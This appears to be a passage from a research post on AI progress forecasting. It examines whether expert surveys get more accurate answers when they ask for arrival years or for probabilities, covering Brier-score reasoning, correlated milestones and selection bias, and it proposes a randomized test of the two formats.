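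These people also held much shorter timelines than ESPAI's respondents. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the 2023 ESPAI gave 2047 on the same definition. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the group was about right on test scores, which on a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. But it also reports that forecasters with median dates after 2030 did about as well as those with earlier ones. If so, accuracy on the tests is no guide to which group's HLMI dates to believe. The post also describes HLMI as AI that is better than people at every "cognitive" task, whereas the survey's wording covered every task, which seems to include physical work.

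*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to come faster than it did.

### Why early arrivals favour whichever wording gives earlier dates

Suppose that, for a set of tasks and a fixed date, one wording leads people to give a probability of a and another leads them to give a lower probability, b. If a share x of the tasks happen by that date, the first wording gets the better Brier score when

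x(1 − a)² + (1 − x)a² < x(1 − b)² + (1 − x)b²,

which simplifies to

x > (a + b)/2.

For the Top 40 song, the forecasts implied a 50% chance among people who gave years and a 27.5% chance among people who gave probabilities, so the midpoint is about 39%. Suppose the gap were the same on all five tasks where people who gave probabilities were more cautious. Levermore counted two of those five as reached, or 40%, which is almost at the midpoint. One more arrival by mid-2026 would make the forecasts of people who gave years more accurate.

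That inequality does not depend on the quality of anyone's judgment. A wording that made people add 20 points to every probability without thinking would score better by the same margin whenever progress was fast, and worse whenever it was slow. A better score for asking for years would therefore show that AI had moved faster than the midpoint between the two sets of answers, not that asking for years draws out more of what people know.

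The tasks provide less evidence about the forecasts than their number suggests, because their outcomes are linked. Better language models improved transcription, question answering and coding in the same few years, so ten milestones reached may amount to only two or three independent tests of the forecasts. A slump in AI research would have delayed all ten.

The forecasts that can be scored so far are also a biased sample. A task with a 50% date of 2050 can resolve by 2026 only if it arrives at least 24 years early. Consider 100 perfectly forecast tasks, where each has an even chance of arriving within 34 years and the same chance of arriving each year until it does. After ten years, about 18 will have arrived, all at least 24 years before their 50% dates. A reader who looked only at those 18 would conclude that the forecasters had expected progress to be far too slow. The other 82 would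 count in the forecasters' favour, but tasks that machines still can't do get less attention.

The absence of HLMI so far is almost no evidence about which wording produces better forecasts, because forecasts under both wordings gave it little chance of arriving this soon. In 2023, people who gave years put a 10% chance on HLMI within 5 years, and people who gave probabilities put a 10% chance on it within 10. Those answers imply chances of about 6% and 3% that it would arrive by late 2026, a little over three years later. Someone who first thought the two forms equally likely to be right would now favour the one with later forecasts by 51 to 49. The same reasoning applies to the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations, because the forecast for FAOL also gave very little chance of an arrival this soon.

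Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation in 2019 between a person's forecasts for narrow milestones and that person's forecast for HLMI. Someone who expected laundry robots soon did not reliably expect HLMI soon, so identifying the people who were right about laundry would do little to help choose between 2047 and 2116. Zhang and colleagues planned to look for a link as more milestones resolved, since accuracy on narrow tasks might still show whose HLMI forecasts deserve more weight.

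### How to find out which format is more accurate

The test would need short-term forecasts with outcomes that people can check. A survey could describe about sixty tasks in language, mathematics, games, robotics and commercial use, and ask when someone will have publicly achieved each one. It would ask about public achievement because ESPAI's criterion, "feasible", is too hard for outsiders to judge. After three years, a small panel that hasn't seen the forecasts would judge whether each task had been achieved.

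Half the respondents, chosen at random, would give probabilities for one, two and three years ahead. The others would give years for 10%, 50% and 90%, with a box for "never". Analysts would fit the same kind of curve to both sets of answers. They would score the whole curve, rather than a single date, by adding up the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome for every month. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reason with an event that is forecast for 7 July and happens on 14 July. A confident forecaster scored only on 7 July looks badly wrong, although she missed by a week.

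The analysts would then have to adjust for one form giving earlier dates than the other. Suppose the tasks arrive after four years on average, while one form's dates average five years and the other's eight. Multiplying the first set by 0.8 and the second by 0.5 makes both average four years. If the analysts work out the multipliers from half the tasks and apply them to the other half, neither form can score better just because its dates are earlier. A form that still scores better must be drawing out better knowledge of which tasks will come first, or a more accurate sense of how uncertain the dates are.

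A survey the size of the 2023 ESPAI would have enough respondents, since it already yields about 125 forecasts per task in each form. Covering enough time is harder, because all the tasks in one survey share the same few years of fast or slow progress. The researchers would have to repeat the survey in several periods, and could add questions from fields that move at other speeds, such as drug approvals or battery prices. LEAP is well placed to run such a test because it already surveys a standing panel every month and scores short-range forecasts. Even if one form clearly did better at three years, it might not do better at thirty, because people know far less about the 2050s than about the next few years.
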